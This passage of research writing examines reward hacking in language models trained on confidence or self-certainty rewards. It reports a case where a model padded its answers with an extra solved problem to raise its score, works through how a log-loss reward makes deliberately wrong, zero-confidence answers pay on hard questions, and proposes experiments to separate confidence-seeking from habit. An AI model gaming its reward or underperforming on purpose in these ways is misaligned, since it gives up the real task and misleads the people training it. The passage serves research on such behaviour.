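In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the model being trained appeared to pursue a higher self-certainty score. A frozen copy of the base model scored its solutions, so it was not scoring itself. After about 100 updates, it began adding a second problem, already solved, to the end of its answers. This raised its self-certainty score, made its answers much longer and caused its accuracy to collapse.

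A simpler explanation, however, is that the smaller model occasionally went on to an unrelated problem after finishing the one it was given, even before training. Solutions with an extra problem would then have scored higher, and credit assignment would have reinforced the habit without requiring the model to represent the score. The larger Qwen2.5-7B did this before any training, and the original training settings strengthened the tendency. Reinforcement can produce brief and repetitive answers in the same way.

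Models can also learn to trade accuracy for a better confidence score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) examines training that rewards both correct answers and well-calibrated statements of confidence. When the rewards were poorly designed, models were less accurate than those trained for accuracy alone, mainly on harder questions.

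For example, suppose a model gets 1 point for a correct answer and loses points equal to the log loss on its stated confidence. If it has a 30% chance of getting a question right, trying its best and stating 30% confidence scores $0.3 - 0.611 = -0.31$ on average. Giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. With a 90% chance, an honest attempt scores 0.57, so giving up scores higher only on hard questions. A model that gave up would be sacrificing its task to lower its loss, as a loss-seeking model might. But training directly rewards giving up, so this too could be a habit rather than a sign that the model seeks low loss.

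To distinguish the two, an experimenter needs to offer the model a way to become more certain, one that training never reinforced. Suppose a model can open one of two files before it answers a question. One contains relevant evidence that leaves several answers possible. The other contains a long, regular list to copy out, which would make the model's text very predictable but wouldn't help it answer the question. A model that pursues confidence should choose the list, if it understands what each file would do, whereas a merely overconfident model should choose the evidence and then be too sure of its answer.

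Another test, for a model that has learned to repeat itself, would be to insert random words after every repetition, so that repeating a phrase makes the next tokens harder to predict instead of easier. Without further training, a model that acts on an estimate of its certainty should soon stop repeating itself, while one that repeats out of habit should continue for longer. The inserted words might also disrupt a habit, so a control condition should insert them equally often but at random points.

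Both tests need to compare the confidence-trained model with the starting model and with copies trained on correct answers or random rewards. The starting model should also run at a lower temperature, chosen so that its entropy matches the confidence-trained model's. If it made the same choices, sharper predictions alone would explain them. If only the confidence-trained model chose the list, the experimenter could steer its internal estimate of how predictable the list would be and see whether the choice changed. Turner's 2025 revision gives a reason to run these tests on larger models, which may already understand what a reward is when training begins.
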